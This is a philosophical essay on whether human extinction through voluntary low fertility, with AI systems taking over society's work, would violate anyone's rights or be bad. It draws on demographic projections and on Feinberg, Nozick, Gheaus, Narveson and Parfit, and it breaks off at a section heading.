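# Human Extinction Through Non-Replacement and the Rights of Existing People

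## What would human extinction by non-replacement look like?

Humanity would go extinct by non-replacement, without any killing, if each generation had too few children to replace itself until the last people died of old age. The subject belongs to existential ethics, the branch of philosophy that asks whether human extinction would be bad or wrong, and why. Torres (2025) recounts in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* that until the nineteenth century almost nobody in the West thought humanity could die out. Most people believed nature was a complete and eternal chain of beings that could not lose a link, and Christians expected the world to end in eternal life for believers. Philosophers have begun to explore the possible views on extinction systematically only since about 2015.

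Humanity could disappear gradually through low birth rates if people freely have few children or none, and AI systems take over the work and institutions they leave behind. This could happen without anyone suffering a recognisable injury. Much of the discussion of human extinction instead concerns catastrophes such as wars and pandemics, where the victims are obvious and so is most of what makes the event terrible. Philosophers disagree about whether a gradual ending would violate anybody's rights and, if not, whether it could still be wrong or bad.

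### The standard case

Real falls in birth rates have mixed causes, some of them unwelcome to the people concerned, so a simplified case makes the moral questions easier to separate. In the standard case, humanity dies out, but nobody kills or sterilises anyone, deceives people about what is happening or bars them from having children. The last people live full lives while AI systems take over running the world.

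In extinction by non-replacement, nobody is killed, so no life ends early, unlike in a nuclear war or an engineered plague. The philosopher David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people, calls this "dying-extinction" and calls extinction by killing "killing-extinction". He considers only dying-extinction permissible.

Forced sterilisation is harder to distinguish from the standard case using population figures. Suppose a laboratory released a virus that made everyone infertile and had no other symptoms. The population would fall exactly as it would if everyone chose to be childless, and every living person could still reach old age. But those who wanted children would have lost the chance because of what someone else did to their bodies.

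A worldwide ban on births works through threats, without physically interfering with anyone's body. It takes away a decision that governments have recognised as people's own. According to the UN Population Division's summary, the Programme of Action of the 1994 International Conference on Population and Development affirmed a basic right of couples and individuals to decide freely and responsibly how many children to have and when. That right counts against the ban, but on a natural reading it also covers the decision to have no children, so it protects the choices that lead to extinction in the standard case.

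The condition against deception excludes a campaign of false claims, such as that any child born now faces a miserable life, which could achieve the same result as a ban with less effort. People in the standard case can find out that births are below replacement and where that leads, but they need not intend extinction. The standard case requires only a great many private decisions, not a compact like the one the philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined, in which everyone alive agrees to have no more children.

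The last people are unlikely to live full lives without help from machines. *Human Extinction* (Swanson and Tayman, 2025) calculates that if births had stopped in 2024, nobody would be under 65 by 2089. Swanson and Tayman, who are demographers, think the collapse of services would probably effectively end humanity at about that point, some 45 years before old age alone would. AI systems that grew food, ran hospitals and looked after the old could remove this cause of early death. But *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations* (Dougan, 2026) argues that if machines keep life comfortable as the population shrinks, hardship never pushes people back towards larger families.

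Dougan expects the machines to remain unconscious tools that stop working once humans are gone. In the standard case, they carry on and may or may not be conscious. If these AI successors have lives of their own, it is a separate question whether those lives could make up for the missing human ones.

Killing, sterilisation and a ban each give living people an obvious grievance, although all three end in human extinction, just as the standard case does. If something is still wrong in the standard case, something other than these grievances must explain it.

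### How fast a population would vanish

Demographers measure fertility by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Replacement, the rate that keeps numbers constant in the long run without migration, is about 2.1. Two children take the place of two parents, and the remainder allows mainly for children who die before they can become parents. If fertility stays at *f*, each generation is *f* ÷ 2.1 times the size of the one before it, so a population that starts at *N* has, after *g* generations, the size

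*N* × (*f* ÷ 2.1)^*g*

At a fertility rate of 1.4 children per woman, the population shrinks to two thirds of its size each generation, so 8 billion people become 5.3 billion, then 3.6 billion, then 2.4 billion. At a rate of 0.7, it shrinks to one third each generation, and fewer than 900 million people remain after two generations. In the table, the population starts at 8 billion and a generation lasts 30 years.

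| Constant fertility | Each generation as a share of the last | Time to fall to about 40,000 people | Time to fall to about 150 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | 88% | 92 generations (2,800 years) | 135 generations (4,000 years) |
| 1.4 | 67% | 30 generations (900 years) | 44 generations (1,300 years) |
| 0.7 | 33% | 11 generations (330 years) | 16 generations (490 years) |
| No births | 0% | within 120 years | within 120 years |

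The two thresholds come from a dispute about the minimum viable population, the smallest group with a good chance of lasting. In a smaller group, relatives have children together, genetic diversity falls, and a single epidemic or a run of bad luck can wipe everyone out. Estimates for humans range from as few as 150 people to as many as 40,000, depending largely on how long the group has to last and how much misfortune it has to survive. Even 40,000 might be too few if they were scattered over several continents and seldom met. Using the higher threshold instead of the lower one makes the date of no return about 400 years earlier at a fertility of 1.4, and about 150 years earlier at 0.7.

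All of these figures are illustrations, because they hold one fertility rate fixed for centuries. World fertility has fallen from 5 in 1950 to 2.24 now, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). Small differences in fertility also add up. Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future* points out that a population halves several generations sooner at 1.7 than at 1.9. The formula gives a little over three generations at 1.7 and seven at 1.9.

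The formula also ignores the mix of ages in a population, but models that track ages give a similar pace. In Dougan's model, a long-term fertility of 1.35 cuts the population tenfold about every 150 years and takes it to 10,000 people in 3002. At 0.6, each tenfold fall takes about 54 years, and the population reaches 10,000 in 2434. For a world without births, Swanson and Tayman project 4.5 billion people in 2064, 484 million in 2104 and none in 2134. They assume that nobody lives past 110, but a few people have, so 120 years is a safer round figure for the time from the last birth to extinction.

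### Where fertility stands now

The world's population is still growing. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts world fertility at about 2.3 births per woman and the population at 8.2 billion. In its central projection, the population peaks at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. The UN puts the probability of a peak within this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent ten years earlier. More than half of all countries already have fertility below 2.1. The world's population keeps rising because past growth has left many young women, who will together have many children even if each has only about two. This momentum accounts for 79 per cent of the increase the UN expects up to 2054.

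The UN's projection ends in 2100, with fertility falling from 2.25 births per woman in 2024 to 1.84. Swanson and Tayman observe that if fertility then stayed at 1.84, the population would eventually reach zero. The first row of the table shows how long that would take.

Several recent estimates are lower than the UN's. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick conclude that humanity has probably been below replacement since 2026, for the first time in its history (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *The Economics of a Shrinking World*, 2026), whereas the UN expects this to happen around 2050. Part of the gap comes from the replacement rate, which they put nearer 2.20 than 2.1 worldwide because more children die young in poor countries (Aris, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, 2026). (With 2.20 in the formula, the 900 years at a fertility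 of 1.4 shrink to about 800.) The rest comes from lower birth counts. In recent data, 37 countries recorded 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3 per cent. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056.

Forecasters disagree most about whether very low fertility recovers. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) compares a neural-network forecast for 130 countries and territories with forecasts from the UN and the Global Burden of Disease study. All three show average fertility falling up to 2038. But of 44 populations that now have fewer than 1.5 births per woman, the UN's central projections show nine returning to at least 1.5, while the neural network's show none. South Korea, at 0.75 in 2024, and Singapore, at 0.87 in 2025, show that a whole country can come close to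 the 0.7 row of the table, though global fertility is far higher.

Swanson and Tayman make the most alarming projection. The ratio of young children to adults of childbearing age fell by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and they assume it will keep falling by 7.5 per cent every five years, which would end humanity in 2394. The arithmetic is sound, but the forecast is weak because it extends one five-year change, from a period that includes a pandemic, over 370 years. By 2109 the projected ratio is about a quarter of today's, roughly as if the whole world had fallen below South Korea's present level and were still falling. Swanson and Tayman acknowledge that the projection takes no account of uncertainty.

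The bioethicist Johnston (2025), in *Reframing Low Birth Rates as an Existential Opportunity*, denies that falling birth rates credibly threaten humanity's existence. She is right for any period that demographers can say much about. The UN projects that the population in 2100, though shrinking by then, will still be two billion larger than today's. The formula also leaves out that groups that keep having large families would make up a growing share of the population. However, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's best guess is only a small rebound, barring a large change in society, and they know of nothing in an economy that pushes fertility back to 2.1. They add that AI could change all of this. Extinction by non-replacement is thus a possibility several centuries off, and the moral questions about it arise even if it is unlikely.

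### Rights, wronging and badness

A claim-right is a right that places a duty on someone else. A lender has a claim-right to repayment, so the borrower has a duty to repay. A borrower who refuses to pay wrongs the lender, who then has grounds to complain that a disapproving neighbour lacks.

A liberty is weaker than a claim-right. People are at liberty to do something when they have no duty to refrain from it. In the standard case, people are at liberty to stay childless unless somebody holds a claim-right that they have children. Such a right would be unusual, because the matching duty would make demands on other people's bodies and take up decades of their lives. It is unclear who would bear that duty, since one couple's childlessness makes no difference to whether humanity survives. The right would also need a holder, and the obvious candidates are the living, the dead, the people who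 will never be born, and humanity as a group.

"Bad" describes outcomes and "wrong" describes acts, so a verdict on one does not settle the other. An earthquake that buries a town is bad, although nobody has done wrong. A nurse who reads a patient's diary out of curiosity wrongs the patient, even if the patient never finds out and nothing worse comes of it. A peaceful end to humanity might therefore be a very bad outcome without anyone having done wrong to bring it about.

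Philosophers also disagree about whether an act can be wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Those who think so can accept impersonal reasons, which do not depend on harm, benefit or wrong to any person. They could object to the standard case even if it harms or wrongs no one.

### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes going extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from being extinct, the state of there being no humans afterwards. Two people may agree that extinction through a pandemic would be bad, but for different reasons. One may object only to the suffering and the eight billion lives cut short. The other may also object to the absence of everyone who would have lived later, a number that the astronomer Carl Sagan put at 500 trillion if humanity lasted another ten million years on Earth. Because both think the pandemic would be bad, they may not notice that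 they disagree about why. The standard case reveals their disagreement because it involves no such suffering or early deaths, only the absence of later people.

Derek Parfit illustrated the same disagreement in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by comparing peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the difference between peace and the first war is greater than the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the second war rules out all future generations.

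Torres distinguishes three possible positions. One is the equivalence view, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct, and the state that follows does not make it any worse. On this view, if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered or died early, nothing bad would have happened. Torres holds a qualified version of this view.

On a further-loss view, being extinct brings losses of its own, such as the happiness of people who would have lived, or the science and art left unfinished. A voluntary extinction may then be less bad than a violent one but still very bad. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy, but he called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

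Pro-extinctionists hold that being extinct would be better than carrying on, because human life contains so much suffering or because humans do so much damage to other species. Most of them reject killing, so they favour a voluntary ending. One such group, the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, has the motto "May we live long and die out". Pro-extinctionists need not think that being extinct would be good, since a pessimist may regard an empty world as merely the least bad one available.

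These positions are primarily about badness, and people who hold different ones can accept the same claim about rights. An equivalence theorist who found that the standard case violates a living person's right would have a reason to object to it, because the violation would occur while humanity was going extinct.

### Who counts as human

Two people who agree that human extinction would be terrible may mean different things by it. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns remarks in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers use the word "humanity" in many ways, without clear agreement. Most people use it to mean the species *Homo sapiens*. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, defines it as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, count any descendants of ours with at least comparable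 moral status as human, even if they are not biological.

The standard case does not count as extinction under Bostrom's definition if the AI successors are intelligent. Under Greaves and MacAskill's definition, it depends on whether the successors matter morally as much as people do and whether they count as our descendants. Torres objects that, with such definitions, a professed concern for human survival can hide a wish to see *Homo sapiens* replaced.

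In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) imagines a future with no human organisms but billions of minds running on computers, copied long ago from human brains, each with a psychology and a virtual body much like ours. Many would hesitate to call that extinction. Mogensen thinks the right definition depends on why one cares about survival. People who want to conserve something valuable that exists now will look for beings similar to us in mind and body. Those who care about which values govern the future may accept very alien descendants, so long as the changes that led to them came about for the right reasons. He adds that hard cases are less likely the nearer the date in question, and the extinction of humanity, however defined, is then more likely to coincide with that of *Homo sapiens*. We can't rely on that coincidence in the standard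 case, because its AI successors are in place before the last people die.

Human extinction here means the end of biological humans (*Homo sapiens*), regardless of what comes after them. Someone who values conscious AI successors as highly as people can accept this definition and still argue that human extinction would be no great loss.

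## Would it violate the rights of anyone alive?

Suppose that everyone alive voluntarily agrees never to have children, perhaps because they have all converted to an ascetic religion that requires sexual abstinence. Humanity ends when the last of them dies. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Joel Feinberg (1974) asked whether this agreement would violate anyone's rights and was inclined to think it would not.

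The example was awkward for him, because the rest of his essay argues that future generations have a right not to be left a ruined planet by us. If they can have that right before they exist, they might seem to have a right to be born as well. His argument against a right to be born, including one step he leaves implicit, is as follows.

1. Only beings that have interests, or will come to have them, can hold rights.
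2. People who do not exist yet have no interests now. Their rights against us are contingent on their coming into existence and having interests then.
3. Under the compact they never come into existence, so there is never anyone whose contingent rights it could violate.
4. Everyone alive has freely agreed to the compact, so none of them can complain of it either.
5. The compact therefore violates no one's rights.

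Feinberg calls the first step the interest principle and gives two reasons for it. A right-holder must be something that others can represent, as a lawyer represents a baby, and a representative needs interests to speak for. A right-holder must also itself be able to benefit. The Taj Mahal deserves careful upkeep, but its custodians maintain it for the people who value it, because a building has no wishes or aims. A dog can have rights because it has appetites and simple purposes.

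To explain the second step, he compares future people to shadowy figures in the distance. If we can tell that the figures are human, it is wrong to throw a bomb at them, even if we don't know who they are or how many there are. The comparison also helps explain the third step, because if the figures turn out to be bushes, the bomb has wronged nobody.

The implicit fourth step rests on the word "voluntarily". It is the only step about living people, and the weakest. "Everyone alive" includes babies, who can't agree to anything. Adults change their minds, and someone who joined the compact at 20 may long for a child at 30. The standard case has no compact. It may well include parents of three who have consented to nothing and are appalled that their neighbours have no children. To cover them, the argument needs a different fourth step, that no living person has a claim-right that other people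 have children. If that is true, the neighbours don't need anyone's consent.

### Rights as control and rights as limits

Many philosophers reject the interest principle, so the argument would be weaker if it depended on that principle. The principle's main rival is the will theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* entry, will theorists hold that the function of a right is to give its holder control over someone else's duty. For example, a computer's owner controls whether a friend has a duty not to use it, because the owner can give or refuse permission.

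On the will theory, only beings that can make choices have rights, which excludes the unborn more firmly than Feinberg does. Hillel Steiner, a prominent will theorist, and Peter Vallentyne admit that this can look odd. Someone who sets a time bomb today seems to wrong the person it will certainly kill, even if that person only comes into existence tomorrow and has no rights yet. Their *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (2009) leaves this puzzle open. The compact does not raise it, because the compact's potential victims never come into existence.

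On the will theory, a right of living people to be succeeded would be strange. Suppose every living person had a claim-right that a certain couple have a child. Each could then hold the couple to their duty or release them from it. The couple would be free to stay childless only if all eight billion people released them, so one stranger on another continent could hold them to the duty by refusing.

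The will theory alone does not rule this out, because it explains what it is to have a right but not which rights people have. Steiner and Vallentyne add the premise of self-ownership, that people own their bodies as fully as anyone can own a thing. Nobody else therefore has a say in how their bodies are used. They conclude that having children is not a duty of justice owed to the possible child, and that it is owed to other people only in special cases, such as under a contract.

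Robert Nozick, who helped revive the idea of natural rights in recent philosophy, thought of rights as limits on what people may do to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that these limits are "side constraints", which hold however much good violating them would achieve. One person may not kill another even if that is the only way to stop a murderer from killing three more. If rights were goals to promote, the single killing would be the better choice, since it would leave fewer violations overall.

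Someone who wanted to minimise rights violations would have a reason to welcome human extinction, because an empty world contains no violations, while someone who wanted as many people as possible to enjoy their rights would have a reason to oppose it. For Nozick, neither reason shows that a right has been violated. He would ask whether anyone has treated a person in a way that no one may, and a couple does nothing to anyone by not having children.

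This confirmation is weaker than it looks. Nozick's basic rights are all negative, meaning they only require others to refrain from doing something. A right to be succeeded would be positive, because it would require others to act. In his theory, positive rights arise only from contracts and other special dealings between people, so his starting assumptions already exclude a general right to be succeeded. Anyone who accepts basic positive rights, such as a starving person's right to food, will want a further argument against a right to be succeeded.

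Nozick also left open whether rights might be overridden to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and someone could argue that human extinction is such a horror. But that would at most excuse overriding the rights of people who don't want children. It would not show that they had violated anyone's rights by staying childless.

### Four endings compared

A theory of rights that implied no violation in the standard case would be worthless if it also implied none in the cases with obvious victims. The table compares the standard case with the three endings that involve force or threats.

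| How humanity ends | Right breached | Who can complain | Would consent remove the complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing | The right not to be killed | Every victim | Disputed, since some philosophers think people cannot waive certain basic rights |
| Forced sterilisation | The right to control one's own body | Everyone sterilised, whether or not they wanted children | Yes, and many people do choose sterilisation |
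| A ban on births | The right to have and raise children without interference | Everyone who faces the threat of punishment | Yes, until somebody changes their mind |
| Free non-replacement | None | Nobody | There is no complaint to remove |

The laboratory that made the virus wrongs people who never wanted children as well as those who did. A woman who never wanted any loses nothing she would have used, but the laboratory has still altered her body without asking her. Interest theorists will say that those who hoped for a family have the graver complaint. A will theorist can say that both have the same complaint, because the laboratory made a decision that was theirs to make. If the virus had evolved in bats, births would still have stopped, but no one would have violated a right. Feinberg defines a right as a claim to something and against someone, and in that case there would be no one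 to claim against.

It is harder to say which right a ban on births breaches. In *The Right to Parent and Duties Concerning Future Generations* (2016), the philosopher Anca Gheaus argues that adults who can raise children adequately have a fundamental interest in doing so, which normally gives them a right to do it. This right to rear children does not automatically include a right to produce them, so a ban that applied only to some couples might leave it intact if they could adopt. A worldwide ban would breach it, because within about two decades there would be no children left to raise. Gheaus accepts that at least some people must have a right to procreate, provided the child is likely to have a life worth living.

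Support from a large majority would not change whether the ban violates anyone's rights. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, holds that the limits on what people may do to one another also limit what they may do through a state. If your neighbours may not threaten you with prison for having a baby, they may not vote to have the state do it either.

A right to have children does not by itself rule out a duty to have them. Australians, for instance, have both a right and a duty to vote. But to show that the same is true of having children, someone would need to explain who is entitled to those children, and why.

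### An interest in being succeeded

If extinction through non-replacement would violate the rights of anyone alive, the best candidate is someone who cares about what happens after their death. Scheffler (2018) argues in *Why Worry About Future Generations?* that people's existing values and attachments give them powerful reasons to want the chain of generations to continue. He calls some of these "reasons of interest". According to a review by Greaves, these arise because the value of many of our activities depends on humanity surviving long after we are gone. For example, planting an avenue of oaks or compiling a dictionary of a dying language loses much of its point if no one comes later.

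The lexicographer may die long before humanity does and never learn that the dictionary has no readers, but people can have interests in things they never find out about. Feinberg imagines someone spreading lies about him to hundreds of people in a remote part of the country, who then despise him. Feinberg never hears of it, but the liar has still injured him, because Feinberg has an interest in his good name as well as in avoiding hurt feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* also allows that later people might set back the interests of earlier ones, or even wrong them. Perhaps later people could also do this by not existing.

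The lexicographer is alive and has an interest at stake, which satisfies Feinberg's interest principle. That means the lexicographer can hold rights, but it doesn't establish which ones. One couple has claimed a similar right in court. In May 2022 Sanjeev and Sadhana Prasad, of Haridwar in northern India, sued their only son and his wife, who had no children after six years of marriage. According to CNN (2022), they sought 50 million rupees (about $643,000) in damages and said they had spent about 20 million raising him. Their lawyer said that they had made him a pilot and that they saw their neighbours playing with grandchildren. The BBC's *Couple in India sue son for not giving them a grandchild* reports that they sued on the grounds of "mental harassment" and wanted the money if no grandchild arrived within a year.

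The parents' longing for a grandchild is serious and easy to sympathise with, but it doesn't oblige their son to have a child. Nor does the money they spent on him, which wasn't a loan to be repaid in grandchildren. If he had promised them a grandchild, he might owe them something, but only because of the promise.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed the best-known test of when an interest grounds a right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rights, a person passes this test if some aspect of their well-being is, other things being equal, a sufficient reason to hold that someone else has a duty. Even a strong interest can fail the test. If your spouse has a winning lottery ticket, you have a strong interest in the lottery paying out, but only your spouse has a right to the payment.

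Whether an interest is a sufficient reason for a duty depends partly on what the duty requires. This one would require pregnancy and years of bringing up a child, and women would bear the heaviest part. The lexicographer's interest in having readers in the year 2300 may be a good enough reason for other people not to burn the dictionary, and perhaps for a library to keep a copy. It is nowhere near enough to justify making a stranger go through a pregnancy. One stranger's pregnancy would also do little for the lexicographer, who needs many strangers to have children and their descendants to do the same.

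Gheaus, who defends an interest theory, holds that a fundamental interest does not amount to a right if people can satisfy it only by violating the rights of others. People may still suffer a harm when the interest goes unmet, but the harm alone does not mean that anyone has wronged them. As long as enough people want children, the lexicographer gets successors without needing a right to them. Once too few do, satisfying the interest in being succeeded would require forcing someone to have a child, so that interest does not amount to a right.

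A defender of a right to successors could reply that this argument assumes its conclusion. If the living were entitled to successors, forcing people to have children would enforce a duty and violate no one's rights. But the right to control one's own body does not depend on any view about extinction. It explains what is wrong with the laboratory virus and why a patient with failing kidneys has no claim to a healthy stranger's kidney. Steiner and Vallentyne say that such a patient may have a claim to extra resources, but never to anyone's kidney. The patient's interest in staying alive is about as strong as any interest a person can have. If even that interest gives no claim on another person's body, neither does an interest in having readers after one's death.

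Gheaus herself offers a more promising way to derive duties about posterity from the interests of living people. Every child has a right to adequate life prospects. For a child who could become an adequate parent, those prospects include enough resources to raise children justly. Raising children justly means leaving them enough to raise children of their own, and so on without end. Today's adults therefore owe today's children a world that can support human life indefinitely. Existing children hold this right, so the argument does not depend on whether the unborn have rights. A generation that consumed so much that its own children could not responsibly become parents would violate that right.

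The standard case need not violate anyone's rights. Gheaus argues that children have a right to a world in which they could raise a family, and people in the standard case can have such a world and decide against a family. A complication arises near the end of the population's decline if one couple wants a daughter who can have children herself, but nobody else is having any. When she grows up, there will be no one her age to have them with. Her parents' neighbours will together have removed an opportunity that Gheaus counts as part of an adequate life. But Gheaus's argument concerns environmental resources, and a right to enough clean water and farmland for a family doesn't include a right that other people have children so that she can have a partner.

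The interest in being succeeded may still support more modest rights. People who want humanity to continue could perhaps claim that their society should not make parenthood ruinously expensive, or that it should help those who want a family but cannot manage one alone. But a society could respect these rights and still die out because too few people chose to have children.

The argument from the burdens of childbearing also depends on technology. If machines could carry pregnancies, a duty to have children would burden people much less, though someone would still have to raise them. But people who wanted successors could then have more children themselves, which would weaken their case for demanding that others have them.

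### Lamentable without a victim

Feinberg thought that the end of humanity would violate no one's rights but would still be "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy". He added that a species whose members could all agree to such a thing would be biologically unsuited to survival anyway. That may be true, but it doesn't affect whether the agreement would be wrong.

The lack of a victim also doesn't prove that the compact would be permissible. Steiner and Vallentyne allow for duties that people owe to no one, and a duty of charity may be an example. A rich person who gives nothing may be acting wrongly, even though no particular poor person can demand the money.

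Feinberg believed that people have duties to protect threatened species, even though he denied that a species can have rights. He explained that we owe these duties to future human beings, on whose behalf we look after the planet. This explains a duty to protect elephants, but it cannot explain a duty to prevent humanity's own extinction under the compact, because there would be no future human beings to owe it to. Feinberg needs another reason for calling that extinction deplorable, and his essay does not give one.

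## Can the never-born or the dead be wronged by it?

Feinberg dealt with the never-born in one sentence, saying that nobody can complain about his compact on their behalf because they will never exist. He did not ask about the dead, although he had argued earlier in the same essay that they can have claims on us. If the never-born or the dead have a valid complaint, extinction by non-replacement wrongs someone even when everyone alive is content with it.

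### Making people happy and making happy people

Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, argued that utilitarianism does not give couples a duty to have children just because the children would be happy. It seems to imply such a duty if promoting happiness means producing as much of it as we can. But happiness always belongs to someone, so any calculation of how an act affects people's happiness assumes that those people exist or will exist. If a couple have a miserable child, the child's misery counts against their decision, but if they decide against a child who would have been happy, there is nobody whose happiness they failed to increase. The child's own welfare can therefore give them a duty not to have a child, but never a duty to have one. *The Nonidentity Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the slogan that made the argument famous, that we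 are in favour of "making people happy" but neutral about "making happy people".

Philosophers call this pattern the procreation asymmetry. *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (Frick, 2014) defends it, defining it as the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life we can foresee will not be worth living, but no moral reason to create a life just because it would be worth living. A couple may still have other reasons to want a child.

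The asymmetry fits most people's judgements about individual families. They think it is wrong for a couple to conceive a child they know will live in agony and die at three, but not wrong for a couple to decide against having a child who would be happy. If the asymmetry is correct, the happiness that never-born people would have had gives us no reason to object to the standard case.

Decades later, after giving up utilitarianism, Narveson granted in *Population and Having Children Now* that it is good for there to be people leading good lives. He still denied that parents benefit a child by creating it, because nobody exists beforehand to receive the benefit. He also distinguished what we may praise or blame people for from what we may force them to do. In his view, only the interests of actual people can justify force, so nobody may make a couple have a child for that child's sake.

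If creating someone cannot benefit them because they did not exist beforehand, it cannot harm them either. Narveson accepts this because he thinks a person can be worse off only compared with how they were before, and before conception there was no such person. Except when a baby is certain to die soon of a horrible disease, his main objection to creating a child with a very hard life is that the parents may leave other people to pay for its care. But the child seems to have a much stronger complaint than the people who pay. Any justification of the asymmetry must therefore explain how creating a wretched life can wrong the person who lives it.

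### Why the uncreated might have no complaint

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns offers two better reasons. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, quote both to dispute them.

According to the first, wronging people means failing to take their interests into account, which we do when we ignore the burdens our choices put on them. Someone we choose not to create never exists and so never bears a burden, but someone we create whose life is agony bears a terrible one. This explains the asymmetry without comparing anyone's condition before and after conception.

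Her other reason is that existing is not an interest but something a person needs in order to have interests, such as an interest in food or friendship. Unlike a child going hungry, never being born deprives nobody. Finneron-Burns takes this idea from the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, who calls existence neutral for this reason.

Beard and Kaczmarek reply that an interest in one's existence is an interest in the kind of life one will have. A life of agony is against the interests of the person who lives it, even though that person had to exist to have any interests. If so, a good life can likewise be in the interests of the person who lives it.

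The remaining reason, about burdens, raises the question of whether people can have a complaint about the outcome we choose if they don't exist in it.

Beard and Kaczmarek also suggest that part of the asymmetry's appeal comes from would-be parents' interest in deciding for themselves. Pregnancy and child-rearing are so demanding that we hesitate to say anyone has a reason to take them on for a stranger's benefit. We can separate this concern from the asymmetry itself by imagining a button that would fill an empty planet with a thousand happy people without burdening anyone. Someone who sees no reason at all to press it believes the asymmetry, while someone who would press it may have found the asymmetry appealing only because they wanted to protect parents' freedom to choose.

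Frick points to road safety as evidence that we ignore the happiness of possible people. A life saved on the roads may lead to many descendants, whose combined welfare would far exceed that of the person saved, yet nobody includes them when deciding whether to build a crash barrier. But Beard and Kaczmarek observe that we also ignore descendants who would have bad lives, even though the asymmetry implies that we should count them. They think we leave out all of these people because we know so little about them.

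### A thousand years each

The most influential reply to Narveson is Parfit's (2017) *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, an unfinished draft he submitted to a journal the day before he died. He imagines a discovery that would let people live to a thousand but make them infertile. Everybody accepts this, so no new generation follows, and humanity ends when the last of them dies. He asks whether this ending would be bad and whether the people who chose it would have done wrong.

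Nobody in this story dies young or acts under threat. The story resembles the standard case, except that the last people get an enormous reward. According to what Parfit calls the strong narrow principles, an outcome cannot be worse, and an act cannot be wrong, if it is worse for no one. They imply that there is nothing to regret here.

He rejects them because of choices that determine which people will exist. Clare can conceive a child now who will die of a disease at 40, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to 80. If she conceives now, her child has a life well worth living and would otherwise never have existed, so her choice is not worse for that child. Most people still think she ought to wait. The same thing happens on a larger scale when a society chooses a cheap energy policy that worsens global warming. The policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive,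 so the people killed by the resulting floods a few centuries later would not have existed without the policy.

Clare's case shows that an outcome can be worse without being worse for anyone. But she is choosing between two possible children, and someone could agree that she should wait while denying that she has any reason to have a child at all. For the thousand-year case, Parfit needs to show that existing can itself be a benefit.

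The usual argument against the idea that being brought into existence can benefit you is that a benefit must leave you better off than you would otherwise have been, and if you had never existed, you would not have been badly off or well off. Parfit disagrees. Some things are good only by comparison, as a sports team is good if it beats other teams, but friendship is good for you because of what it is like. In the same way, a happy life can be good for the person who lives it even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Parfit calls this an existential benefit.

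His best evidence is the case of Sam, who will either suffer for fifty years or never exist. Almost everyone agrees that such a life would be bad for Sam. We can't explain this by saying that he would have been better off unborn, since there would have been no Sam to be better off. The natural explanation is that suffering is bad for him in itself. But then happiness should also be good in itself for a happy person, and it would be arbitrary to count the harm but not the benefit.

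*Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, by Kaczmarek and Beard, adds an example from the Cold War. We are grateful to people such as Stanislav Petrov, who disobeyed orders during a false alarm and helped avert a nuclear war. Many of us would not have been born if the war had happened, so he did not make us better off than we would otherwise have been. If our gratitude makes sense, he seems to have done something good for us anyway. The example is suggestive, though some of our gratitude may be on behalf of people who were already alive.

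### From benefits to a verdict

Parfit builds existential benefits into his wide person-affecting principle. On this principle, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it would benefit the people in it less than the other would benefit the people in it, even if they are different people. Clare's conceiving now would be worse, for example, because that child would live 40 years, while a different child conceived later would live 80. Parfit argues that the thousand-year life is worse because it is much less good for us than humanity's survival would be for the very many people who would come later.

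How much life non-replacement would prevent depends largely on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. As a rough illustration, if 8 billion people each live for a thousand years, they live 8 trillion years in total. If the population instead stayed at 8 billion for a million years, with each person living to 80, the total would be a thousand times as large, but each person would live less than a tenth as long.

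Parfit's final version, the wide dual principle, counts both the total benefit to everyone and the benefit to each person, and gives more weight to the second. He would prefer a million people at a welfare level of 1,000 to 100 billion people at level 1, although the larger population has a hundred times as much total welfare. So on his principle, extinction is not always worse if the last people each live a thousand years. A million further years of humanity would very plausibly outweigh their longer lives, but two thousand might not, since there would be only twice as much life in total. In the standard case, the last people gain no extra centuries, and the principle counts extinction as clearly worse if later people would have lived as well as they do.

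It is harder to say whether anyone acts wrongly. Parfit says it is wrong to make things go much worse when we could do something else that is not worse for anyone, violates no rights and has no other moral flaw. This rule covers Clare, who loses nothing by waiting. But it doesn't cover people who would each give up more than nine hundred years by turning down the thousand-year life, or people who would give up a good deal by having children they don't want. Parfit also allows that we may sometimes be right to help existing people even though helping future people would make things go better, just as parents may save their own child instead of several strangers' children. His argument that the ending would be bad is therefore much stronger than his argument that it would be wrong.

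Parfit also does not say that it would wrong the never-born. He accepts that if we don't create people, there will be no actual people with reasons to regret it, but says that if we do create them, they will have reasons to be grateful. But people can be grateful for something they had no right to, like a stranger's gift. He promised to return to whether an act can be wrong when it wrongs nobody, but the draft breaks off before he does.

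### Existential claims

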